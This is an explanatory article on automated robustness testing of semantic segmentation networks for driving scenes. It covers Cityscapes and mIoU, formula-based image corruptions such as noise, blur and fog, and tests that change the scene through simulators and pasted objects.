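# Automated robustness tests for semantic segmentation of driving scenes

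## Semantic segmentation of road scenes and the parts of a robustness test

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. In automated driving, a neural network does this for each camera frame to identify what is around the vehicle and where. These networks are often trained on photographs taken in daylight and fair weather, and their output can get worse when the image is noisy, blurred, foggy or dark. A robustness test measures how much worse it gets, and an automated robustness test uses a program to do this over thousands of images without a person checking each result.

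### From camera frame to label map

A segmentation network takes a colour image, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and outputs a grid of the same height and width with one class per pixel. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) showed in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* how to build such a network from one designed to classify whole images. They converted its last layers, which discard position, into layers that keep it, and added a step that enlarges the coarse result to the size of the input.

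Most segmentation networks have two parts. The backbone extracts features from the image at reduced resolution, and the decoder turns these features into a full-size map. The final layer gives every pixel one probability per class (Rassekh, *Backbone Matters*, 2026). A pixel at the kerb might get 0.60 for sidewalk, 0.35 for road and 0.05 for everything else. The label map keeps only the most probable class, here sidewalk, and the probability of that class serves as a measure of the network's confidence.

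The map shows the shape of each region, but it does not count objects. Two pedestrians walking side by side form one patch of the class person. Separating them is a different task, as is object detection, which draws a box around each object. *AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a segmentation network for driving, lists what the rest of a driving system takes from the map: the boundary between drivable surface and sidewalk or vegetation, the position of people, vehicles and buildings, and cues such as signs and lane markings. The planning software uses these to lay out a path, place the car within its lane and avoid obstacles.

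Some errors therefore matter more than others. If the network labels a strip of sidewalk as road, the drivable area will include a place where people walk. If it labels a person as road, an obstacle disappears from the map. A few wrong pixels along the edge of a tree probably make no difference.

### Cityscapes and its classes

Many tests start from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They drove a car with a camera behind the windshield through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and had 5,000 of the images labelled in fine detail. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and no city appears in more than one set. The organisers withhold the test labels, so robustness studies usually use the 500 validation images, whose labels are public.

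The annotators labeled 30 classes, of which the evaluation uses 19. Six of these are vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and two are for people (person and rider). The other 11 are road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. The evaluation treats the remaining classes, such as tunnels, trailers and parking areas, as "void" and ignores their pixels.

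Some class definitions are not obvious from their names. Someone pushing a bicycle is labelled as a person, while someone sitting on a bicycle or in a wheelchair is labelled as a rider. According to Cityscapes' *dataset overview*, labelled objects never have holes, so a car's window is labelled as part of the car. Sky visible between leaves is likewise labelled as part of the tree, so a network that correctly identifies it as sky loses points.

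Labelling and checking one image took more than an hour and a half on average. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images, Cordts and colleagues found that they agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% excluding pixels that either annotator had marked as void.

The recordings cover spring, summer and autumn, in daylight. The team avoided heavy rain and snow because they believed such conditions need their own datasets and techniques. Even in these mild conditions, a network that they trained on the validation images scored 3.8 percentage points better on pictures from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and 4.5 points better on cold days. They attributed this to the softer light under cloud.

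### Pixel accuracy, IoU and mIoU

The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of all pixels. It has a serious defect for road scenes, where a few classes fill most of the picture. The usual remedy is intersection over union (IoU), computed for each class separately:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP (true positives) is the number of pixels of that class that the network labelled correctly, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels of the class that it missed. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the unweighted average of the IoU values over all classes, so traffic lights count as much as road.

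If a test set has 950 road pixels and 50 person pixels, a model that labels every pixel as road has an accuracy of 950/1,000, or 95%. For road, TP is 950, FP is 50 and FN is 0, so the IoU is 0.95. For person, TP is 0 and FN is 50, so the IoU is 0. The mIoU is the average of the two, 47.5%. A second model that finds 25 of the 50 person pixels but is otherwise identical has an accuracy of 97.5%, only 2.5 points higher. Its IoU is 0.50 for person and about 0.97 for road, which raises the mIoU to roughly 74%.

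The gap between pixel accuracy and mIoU is just as clear in practice. Rassekh trained 52 networks on BDD100K, a driving dataset from the United States. Of the 46 that remained after excluding six unusually good or bad ones, 40 had a pixel accuracy between 78% and 86%, but all 46 had an mIoU between 31.6% and 44.3%.

mIoU has blind spots too. Evaluators add up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before dividing, so within the class person a pedestrian close to the camera, who fills many pixels, outweighs several distant ones. Fine detail also counts for little. When Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct labels by a factor of 16, enlarged them again and scored the result as if a network had produced it, it still reached 84.6%. For comparison, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SegFormer*, reported 84.0% on the Cityscapes validation images for the largest version of their network. An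 mIoU in the eighties is compatible with thin poles and far-off people going missing.

### Convolutional and transformer backbones

Robustness comparisons often group networks by backbone, and there are two main types. A convolutional backbone passes small filters over the image, so each value it computes depends on a small neighbourhood, and a wider area can influence a pixel's label only after many layers. A transformer backbone cuts the image into patches, 4 by 4 pixels at the first stage of SegFormer, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from patches that may be far apart. Xie and colleagues compared SegFormer with DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network that appears in many robustness tests. They found that the area with real influence on the output stayed relatively small in DeepLabv3+ even at the deepest stage, whereas in SegFormer it stretched far across the scene.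 A network can also use both types, as AD-SAM does by running one of each side by side. A network's quality also depends on its decoder. In Rassekh's comparison, the same backbone reached an mIoU of 62.6% with one decoder and 42.6% with another.

### What counts as robustness

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) gives the definition that most of these studies follow in practice, which is to train a model on clean images and then validate it on corrupted ones. If the network has already trained on the same noise, the test measures something closer to ordinary accuracy. The definition allows researchers to compare how much performance different networks lose, but it doesn't set a threshold for how much loss a vehicle can tolerate.

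A corruption is a disturbance chosen without knowledge of the model, such as noise, blur or artificial fog. Noise, for example, might represent the grainy picture a camera takes at dusk. The test applies the same formula to every image, whichever network is being tested, at a severity that usually ranges from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong).

An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed to make one particular model fail as badly as possible. A typical rule allows each colour value to move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. The attacking program adjusts the image over, for example, 20 rounds, each time in the direction that increases the model's error. The street may look much the same to a person, while the model labels a pedestrian on the crossing as road. Researchers disagree about whether robustness tests should include such attacks. Kamann and Rother exclude them as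 typically unrealistic. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 76 segmentation models, includes them as a stand-in for the worst case.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. It occurs when a network trained on dry German streets in summer is used to label a snow-covered road at night, or when a network trained in Germany is used in New York, where signs, markings and vehicles look different. The literature often counts corruptions as distribution shift too, since a noisy image also differs from the training images. In practice, though, a corruption is applied to an image with known labels, while a photo of a real snowy street has no matching clean image.

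*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports only a modest link between models' performance under attacks and under corruptions, and only for one of the two ways of limiting the attack. A good result on one type of test thus gives little assurance about the other.

### The test as a chain

A robustness test applies a disturbance to a source image and runs a model on the disturbed image. A test oracle, which is whatever determines if the model's output is right, then checks that output. Finally, the test scores the result and combines the scores into an aggregate.

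The benchmark by Kamann and Rother illustrates the parts of a robustness test. For road scenes, they applied 19 corruptions, most of them at five severities, to the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They tested six other networks alongside DeepLabv3+ with six backbones, all trained on clean images. The oracle was the human labels of the undisturbed images, and the score was mIoU, averaged over the severities of each corruption. Including two further datasets, every model processed almost 400,000 images. DeepLabv3+ with its strongest backbone had an mIoU of 78.6% on clean Cityscapes images, 64.1% in artificial fog and 14.9% under Gaussian noise, which adds a random value to every pixel.

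Those networks are now outdated, but the test procedure has changed little. Under the same noise, the largest SegFormer kept 57.8%. More recently, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which presents a training method against corruptions, reports mIoU gains of 2.3 to 6.3% on Cityscapes-C, the Cityscapes validation images with such corruptions applied.

"Automated" describes the running of this chain. People still design every link of it.

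| Link | What the program does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | Loads images and their labels | Which dataset, and so which cities, seasons and light |
| Disturbance | Alters every image at every severity | Which corruptions, and how strong each severity is |
| Model | Computes a label map per image | Which networks to test, and what they may train on |
| Test oracle | Compares each pixel with its label | Whether the old label still holds for the altered image |
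| Score | Counts hits and misses per class | Which score to use and which classes count |
| Aggregation | Reduces many scores to a few | Average or worst case, and over which severities |

Most of the saving in labour comes from the oracle, which can reuse existing labels. At an hour and a half each, the 500 validation images took about 750 hours to label. If a corruption leaves every object in place, the same labels still apply, so using it at five severities produces 2,500 labelled images with no further labelling. When a corruption moves objects, the labels must be changed to match. Kamann and Rother, for example, included lens distortion, which bends the image, and applied the same formula to the labels.

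But an altered image cannot always inherit correct labels from the original. If artificial fog completely hides a distant pedestrian, the inherited label is still "person" at pixels that now show only fog. Photographs of real bad weather have no original image from which to inherit labels. Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, considered it unworkable to label enough images by hand for every season, time of day and camera setting. They instead used lidar, a laser scanner on the same vehicle, to mark the road surface, which automates the oracle for that one class.

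Papers that use the same terms can still apply different disturbances, so their corruption results may not be comparable even on the same 500 images. Xie and colleagues built their Cityscapes-C from 16 corruptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* applies 15 to its datasets, which include Cityscapes, and only 12 appear in both lists. For noise, Kamann and Rother, and later Xie and colleagues, used only the three weakest of the five severities. Including the other two would very likely have lowered the average.

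The way results are aggregated can reverse a ranking. In Kamann and Rother's benchmark, GSCNN has a clean mIoU of 80.9% and DilatedNet has 68.6%. Averaging their published results over all 19 corruptions gives about 42% for GSCNN and 33% for DilatedNet, so GSCNN looks more robust. But GSCNN's lowest result is 2.6%, under noise that sets scattered pixels to extreme values, while DilatedNet's lowest is 12.5%, in artificial snow. Someone who cares about the worst case would pick DilatedNet. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses the worst corruption as its main measure and reports that its general findings also hold for averages, but those findings are trends across dozens of models, so they don't guarantee that the two measures will favor the same model in any given pair.

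## Corrupting images by formula: noise, blur, weather and camera faults

Most corruption tests of driving networks use functions first written to test the recognition of single objects in photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced 15 functions that each take an image and a severity from 1 to 5 and return a corrupted copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each function at every severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of each image.

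The table lists the 15 functions and the conditions they imitate. The settings come from the code, and the Python library yamle contains an adapted copy of it.

| Group | Function | What it imitates | Setting at levels 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | Standard deviation 0.08, 0.18, 0.38 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Light arriving as separate particles | Particles per fully bright pixel 60, 12, 3 |
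| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | Share of colour values replaced 3%, 9%, 27% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | Camera out of focus | Radius 3, 6, 10 pixels |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | View through frosted glass | Pixel swaps over up to 1, 2, 4 pixels |
| Blur | Motion blur | Fast camera movement | Spread 3, 8, 15 pixels |
| Blur | Zoom blur | Fast approach to an object | Enlargement up to about 10%, 20%, 30% |
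| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | Weight of the original image 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | Weight of the ice 0.4, 0.7, 0.75 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | Fog strength 1.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Weather | Brightness | Stronger daylight | Brightness raised by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Flat lighting | Contrast reduced to 40%, 20%, 5% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretched or squeezed regions | Several settings at once |
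| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarged low-resolution image | Resolution reduced to 60%, 40%, 25% |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Heavily compressed file | Quality 25, 15, 7 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich also wrote four extra corruption functions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Developers can use these to tune a model while keeping the 15 test corruptions unseen. Kamann and Rother instead included all four in their tests, along with 12 of the original 15.

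### How Cityscapes-C came about

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, brought the 15 corruption functions to road scenes. They applied each function at five severities to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, producing 37,500 corrupted images. They used these to test object detectors, and segmentation researchers later adopted the same dataset.

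The original functions were written for square images of a fixed size, but a Cityscapes frame measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Michaelis and colleagues therefore generalised the code to images of any shape and published it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to PyPI's *imagecorruptions* page, they also rewrote the motion blur so that it no longer needs an external graphics library. yamle also has its own version of motion blur. Two copies of Cityscapes-C can therefore differ if their makers used different code. They can also differ because many functions include randomness, such as a new cloud of fog for every image.

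Image size also affects how severe a corruption is. In yamle, defocus blur at level 3 has a radius of 6 pixels for any image more than 64 pixels wide, so each point spreads into a disc 13 pixels across. That is about 6% of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, but 0.6% of the width of a Cityscapes frame. A setting that smears the main object in a small photograph will barely affect a nearby car in a road scene, though it can still blot out a pedestrian only 10 pixels wide.

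### Four functions step by step

In the formulas below, I is the original value of a pixel in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and I′ is the corrupted value. The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

For Gaussian noise, the formula is

I′ = I + σ·z

Here z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the program draws a new z for every pixel and colour channel. For levels 1 to 5, σ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, level 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 46. For dark asphalt with a value of 60, about two thirds of the corrupted values then lie between 14 and 106. At level 5 the standard deviation is 97, and more than a quarter of these values drop to zero.

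Defocus blur replaces every pixel with the average of its surroundings:

I′(p) = (1/N) · Σ I(q), summed over the N pixels q within distance r of pixel p

The radius r is 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels at levels 1 to 5, and the code slightly softens the edge of the disc. At level 3 the disc contains 113 pixels, so a pixel in the middle of a 4-pixel-wide pole becomes roughly 41% pole and 59% background. At level 5 the pole's share falls to about a quarter.

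Frost is a typical weather overlay. The program picks a photograph of ice crystals, cuts a random piece out of it and adds this piece, F, to the image:

I′ = a·I + b·F

From level 1 to level 5, the weight a of the original image falls from 1 to 0.6, while the weight b of the ice rises from 0.4 to 0.75. At level 3 both are 0.7, so a road pixel of value 60 becomes 196 under a bright crystal of value 220 and 56 under a dark gap of value 20. The crystals appear sharp because they come from a close-up photograph, but on a real windscreen, ice a few centimetres from a camera focused on the road would usually be blurred.

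For JPEG compression, the program saves the image as a low-quality JPEG file and opens it again. Saving splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength F of each pattern to a multiple of a step size q:

F′ = q · round(F/q)

Lower quality means larger steps. The five levels use quality 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7 out of 100. In the most common JPEG software, a step of 16 in the standard table grows to 53 at quality 15 and to 114 at quality 7. A pattern with a strength of 20 becomes 16 when the step is 16, but it vanishes when the step is 53. Fine texture such as the grain of asphalt also disappears, and the edges of the blocks become visible. All images in ImageNet-C have a little of this damage, including those with other corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed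 JPEG files.

### Sensor noise and lens errors closer to real cameras

Kamann and Rother thought these functions were a good selection but not realistic enough, so they added their own noise model, lens blur and lens distortion.

In photographs from real cameras, dark areas are noisier than bright ones. Simulated Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere, while simulated shot noise is stronger in bright areas. The standard deviation of shot noise is √(I/c), where I is the pixel's value and c is the number of particles per fully bright pixel. At level 3, this is about 0.09 for a dark pixel (I = 0.1) and 0.20 for a medium grey one (I = 0.5). Light on a real sensor also fluctuates more in bright areas, but the camera brightens dark tones when it converts the raw signal into an ordinary picture, which amplifies their noise.

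Kamann and Rother's noise model imitates this by adding the noise on a different brightness scale and then converting back:

I′ = log₂(2^I + w·(N_lum + N_chrom))

N_lum and N_chrom are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weight w depends on the severity. N_lum is the same for all three colour channels of a pixel, which produces grey grain. N_chrom differs between the channels and produces coloured specks.

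The logarithm makes the noise stronger in dark pixels than in bright ones. If the term with w is 0.1, a dark pixel goes from 0.1 to 0.229, a rise of 33 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. A bright pixel goes from 0.8 to 0.881, a rise of 21 steps. For small amounts of noise, black pixels change twice as much as white ones.

The lens blur uses a point spread function, which describes how a lens spreads the light from a single point over neighbouring pixels. Defocus blur applies the same disc everywhere, but a real lens is sharper in the centre of the image than at the edges. Kamann and Rother computed three such functions with Zemax, a program for designing optical systems, and varied the shape of the spot with its distance from the centre. Most of the light stays in a small core, so this blur is mild, and it lowered mIoU by only about 2 points for most of their models.

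The lens distortion is barrel distortion, which makes the picture bulge outwards. It moves each pixel towards or away from the centre by an amount that depends on the pixel's distance from the centre. Carmakers can measure and correct this distortion, but a lens's properties change over time and with the environment, so some error may remain. Correcting the image also requires computing new pixel values, which can lose detail.

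The label map needs the same distortion as the colour image, but its pixel values cannot be computed by averaging neighbours. If road is 0, sidewalk 1 and building 2, averaging a road pixel and a building pixel gives 1, which creates a strip of sidewalk where there is none. Kamann and Rother therefore gave each new label pixel the class of its nearest neighbour in the original map.

The same problem affects the elastic transformation, one of the 15 standard functions. It shifts parts of the image at random, but in yamle the function returns only the image. At level 3, it moves the points that control the overall warp by up to 2% of the image size, or about 20 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels high. If a tester keeps the old labels, a network's score falls when it outlines objects in their new positions. This matters less for object detection, where a box around a large car still fits fairly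 well after a small shift. Kamann and Rother left out the elastic transformation.

### Fog that depends on distance

Fog affects an image in two ways. Droplets in the air scatter some of the light from an object away from the camera, and they also scatter daylight into it. Let L be the brightness of the fog itself and β the share of light lost per metre. Over a very short distance Δx, light of brightness I loses β·I·Δx and gains β·L·Δx, so it changes by

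ΔI = β·(L − I)·Δx

The difference between the object and the fog therefore shrinks by the same fraction with every metre. For an object with a clear-weather brightness of R at distance d, adding up these changes gives

I = R·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

The transmission t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. The table gives an example for fog with β = 0.02 per metre and a brightness of L = 0.8, where a pedestrian in a dark coat (R = 0.2) stands in front of a lighter wall (R = 0.5).

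| Distance | Transmission t | Coat | Wall | Difference on the scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 76 |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 63 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 28 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 10 |

At 10 metres the pedestrian is still easy to see. At 100 metres the difference is 10 steps, about half the standard deviation of the weakest Gaussian noise in the standard suite, which is about 20 steps.

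The fog function in the suite does not use distance. It generates a random cloud pattern P with values between 0 and 1 and mixes it into the image. If the brightest pixel in the image has the value 1, the formula is

I′ = (I + c·P) / (1 + c)

At level 3 the fog strength c is 2.5, so every pixel keeps 1/3.5, or 29%, of its original contrast. In fog with β = 0.02, this is correct only for an object 63 metres away. A car 10 metres ahead should keep 82%, and one at 150 metres should keep 5%, so the overlay makes nearby objects too faint and distant ones too clear. The cloud's density varies randomly across the picture, so a thick patch may cover the car in front while the end of the street shows through a gap.

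Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the distance-based model to create Foggy Cityscapes, a set of 20,550 images made by adding synthetic fog to real clear-weather photographs. The versions Michaelis and colleagues used have β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, these values correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres.

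This method needs the distance of every pixel. The Cityscapes car carried two cameras side by side, and software can estimate distance from the differences between their views. These estimates contain errors and gaps, so Sakaridis and colleagues had to clean and complete them first. Where an estimate is still wrong, the fog looks too thick or too thin, and a distant wall may stand out too clearly. The model also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and has a single brightness. This is reasonable for even fog by day, but not for drifting fog banks or for headlights shining into fog at night.

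### Rain, dirt, glare and failed pixels

Some image disturbances arise on the windscreen or inside the camera, and the standard suite covers only some of these.

The spatter function imitates water drops on the lens at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5. It generates random noise, smooths it into blobs and keeps only those above a threshold. It paints water as a pale turquoise tint with shaded edges, which leaves the scene visible underneath, so the network has to work with a tinted image. The mud is brown and hides at least 80% of what lies behind it, so the network can only infer the hidden pixels from their surroundings.

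A real raindrop on a windscreen acts as a small lens, showing a distorted, often upside-down view of the street. Computing this view requires the shape of the drop and the position of the camera behind the glass. Michaelis and colleagues cite von Bernuth and colleagues, who simulated such drops and found that an object detector performed worse on the altered images.

**Glare.** None of the 15 functions represents a low sun or oncoming headlights. The brightness function is the closest, but it raises the brightness of the whole image by the same amount. Glare is strongest around the light source and spreads a weaker veil over the rest of the picture. A simple model would add a brightness G that decreases with distance from the source:

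I′ = I + G

Where G is large, the image permanently loses information. If G is 0.4, a white lane marking with a value of 0.9 and light concrete with a value of 0.7 both end up at the maximum of 1 and look identical. Further away, where G is small, they can still be told apart.

A camera behind a windscreen looks through curved, sloping glass of slightly uneven thickness. The glass can blur or shift the image, and the effect depends on where the light passes through it. Kamann and Rother's lens models cover both effects, with a blur that varies across the image and a distortion that is applied to the labels as well. But their distortion is symmetrical around the centre of the image, and there is no reason to expect that symmetry from a windscreen.

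Impulse noise sets randomly chosen colour values to the minimum or maximum. Hendrycks and Dietterich link it to bit errors, while *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (Altındiş, Dalva et al., 2021) attributes it to defects in the sensor or the recording hardware. It is an extreme model of failed pixels. A Cityscapes frame has 6.3 million colour values, and even level 1 replaces about 189,000 of them. Level 3 changes 9% of the values, and since each pixel has three, about a quarter of all pixels have at least one wrong colour value. Simulating a few dead pixels or one dead column would need a different function.

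The standard functions also draw a new pattern for every image, whereas dirt and dead pixels stay in the same place from one frame to the next. Over 500 images, random blobs of mud cover every part of the view at some point, and the test measures the average loss of accuracy. A real patch of mud might cover the right-hand kerb for the whole journey. Testing for that would require keeping the pattern fixed, running all the images through the network and repeating this with the patch in different positions.

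### What a severity level means

In Foggy Cityscapes, severity is a physical quantity, the light lost per metre. Levels 1 to 5 in the standard suite have no physical unit, and Hendrycks and Dietterich describe them as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Some functions have one setting that rises or falls steadily, such as the radius of the defocus blur. Others have several settings that change in different directions. In yamle's snow function, the factor that enlarges the flakes is 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5 over the five levels, while other settings change the flakes' number, brightness and blur. Fog has the same strength at levels 3 and 4, which differ only in the texture of the cloud.

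Two functions at the same level can disturb an image by different amounts, even within one group. Kamann and Rother measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the corrupted Cityscapes images, where a higher value means a cleaner image.

| Noise function | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 13.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Impulse | 11.2 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
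| Shot | 14.2 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Speckle | 17.0 | 14.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Kamann and Rother's model | 20.5 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 | 7.1 |

The paper's realistic noise at level 5 is about as strong as Gaussian noise at level 3. If a network does better on realistic noise than on Gaussian noise at the same level, the most likely reason is that the realistic noise is weaker. The signal-to-noise ratio at a given level also depends on the dataset. For Gaussian noise at level 1, it is 13.2 on Cityscapes but 18.6 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, probably because the street scenes in Cityscapes are darker.

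Adjusting all corruptions to change the pixels by the same amount probably would not make them equally damaging. Michaelis and colleagues tested whether the size of the change predicts the damage by running an object detector on corrupted PASCAL VOC images. They measured the change as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the original and corrupted values. The detector tended to keep slightly more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45).

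A uniform grey area with a value of 0.5 shows how this can happen. Brightness at level 3 raises every pixel to 0.8, an error of 0.3. Impulse noise at level 3 changes 9% of the values by 0.5 each, an error of 0.15. But the brighter area is still uniform, while the noisy one is full of specks that a network may mistake for texture. Structural similarity, a measure designed to match how people judge image quality, did correlate in the expected direction, but only at 0.48.

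There is thus no simple way to put different corruptions on the same scale, and comparing several networks under one corruption is safer than comparing one network under several. Hendrycks and Dietterich try to correct for unequal difficulty by dividing each network's errors by those of a reference network.

Some studies avoid part of the problem by using only level 3. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, chose it for all 15 corruptions on Cityscapes because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Altındiş and colleagues, who tested networks that outline each object separately, found that level 3 looked realistic and was hard enough. Using one level also cuts the test runs for each network from 75 to 15.

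Using a single level does not make the corruptions comparable, though, since the signal-to-noise ratio at level 3 still ranges from 6.4 to 14.4. It also hides how performance changes as conditions get worse. A network whose performance declines steadily can have the same score as one that performs well up to level 3 and then gets much worse. If a corruption function produces different effects at different levels, testing one level covers only some of them. Altındiş and colleagues tested spatter at level 3, for example, so they tested their networks on water but not on mud.

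Testing corruptions one at a time is also a simplification, since an image taken on a wet night may contain drops, blur and noise together. Altındiş and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which every image received four corruptions, one from each of the noise, blur, weather and digital categories. They had to go down to level 1 because the images were no longer recognisable at level 3.

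## Changing the scene: simulators, inserted objects and generated images

A corruption function can make a street look foggy or grainy, but it can't put a pedestrian in front of a bus or turn summer into winter. To make such changes, testers can build the street in a simulator, paste objects into real photographs, or have a generative model repaint the photographs. The more a program changes in a real photograph, the less of the original label map testers can safely reuse. When a network fails on one of these new images, the scene may be hard, or the program that made the image may have left flaws in it.

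### Simulators

A driving simulator stores a town as a three-dimensional model and renders the view of a camera at any position. Because it tracks which object each pixel shows, it can also produce a label map, a second image in which each colour stands for a class. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) describes this for CARLA, an open-source simulator whose segmentation camera distinguishes 27 classes. A tester can move a car or start a rainstorm and get a new label map with every frame.

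*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) used CARLA to produce 2.5 million labelled frames in eight locations, with adjustable cloud, rain, fog, time of day and numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Conditions stay constant in 4,250 sequences and change gradually in another 600, for example from clear weather to rain and back.

To measure the effect of the conditions, they trained networks only on clear daytime frames and tested them on the rest. The table gives the results for a convolutional segmentation network and, for comparison, an object detector. The detector's score is mean average precision (mAP), which also ranges from 0 to 100%.

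| Condition | Segmentation, mIoU | Object detection, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime | 83.6% | 46.9% |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3% | 47.4% |
| Overcast | 79.4% | 41.1% |
| Fog | 62.4% | 21.0% |
| Rain | 54.6% | 41.3% |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8% | 37.3% |
| Night | 42.8% | 15.4% |

Night is the worst condition for both networks, but daytime weather affects them differently, so a test of one task is a poor guide to the other. Rain lowers the segmentation network's score by 29 points and the detector's by fewer than 6, while fog more than halves the detector's score. One possible reason is that rain changes the look of large surfaces such as the road, which a detector does not need to label.

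The sequences in SHIFT start from random states, so the rainy and clear frames show different traffic. Averaging over many sequences reduces this problem, and repeating the same drive avoids it. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) tests SegFormer on the same scenario from Virtual KITTI, a simulated driving dataset, in normal weather and with weather effects. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses a stricter design to test stop-sign recognition. The simulated car always approaches the sign on the same road at the same speed, and only the weather and the objects blocking the view change, so any difference in the output must come from those changes.

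Simulators can also vary the obstacles. The tool in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) adds, removes and modifies them to test the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system.

A simulator recomputes the labels after each change, so they always match the objects in the simulated scene, though not necessarily what is visible. If the label camera ignores fog, it will mark a pedestrian whom the fog hides completely. Synthetic fog causes the same problem in photographs.

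A simulator can also produce conditions that never occur in the real world. Most of the changing sequences in SHIFT last 40 seconds and reach the new condition halfway through, so day can become night in 20 seconds. Sun and colleagues also gave all combinations of conditions equal shares of the data. This is useful for comparing conditions, but a score averaged over the whole dataset is a poor guide to performance in an ordinary year of driving.

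It is harder to tell whether a failure is due to the rain or to the way the simulator draws rain. Sun and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training and testing on images from the same simulator, CARLA, so the network has already been trained on its cars and buildings. But they are testing a network trained on simulated streets, and a real car would use a different one. If a tester instead takes a network trained on Cityscapes and runs it in CARLA, both the weather and the style of the images change. Running it in simulated clear weather first would at least show how much performance it loses from the change in style alone.

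### Pasting objects into real photographs

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, changed real Cityscapes images and their label maps together. Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Woodlief and colleagues call their general approach semSensFuzz, and their tool for camera images can add a car or a person, or recolour a car.

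To add a car, the program picks an image that contains a road and then a car from another image. Nothing may cover part of the car, and its longer side must measure at least 100 pixels. The program pastes it at the same pixel position it had in its own image, so that its size and angle have a chance of fitting the new street. Before that, the car must pass three checks:

- The vanishing points of the two images, where parallel lines such as the edges of the road seem to meet, must lie in the same quarter of the picture.
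- The lower left corner of the car's bounding box must be on the road.
- The car's median brightness must be within about 2% of the brightness of the area it will cover.

The program then labels the pasted pixels as "car" in the label map and keeps the old labels everywhere else. Recolouring a car is simpler because its class doesn't change. The program shifts the hue of the whole car, which leaves dark windows almost unchanged but can turn the brake lights blue.

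Moving and removing objects proved too difficult. When a car is removed, the program has to fill in the street behind it and give every new pixel the correct class. Woodlief and colleagues tried a tool that fills such gaps, but it left visible distortions where the car had been. This is less of a problem in tests of object detectors, because their labels cover only the objects. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves, adds, rotates, rescales and recolours traffic lights, fills any gaps with image-editing software, and then only has to update the boxes and colours in the labels.

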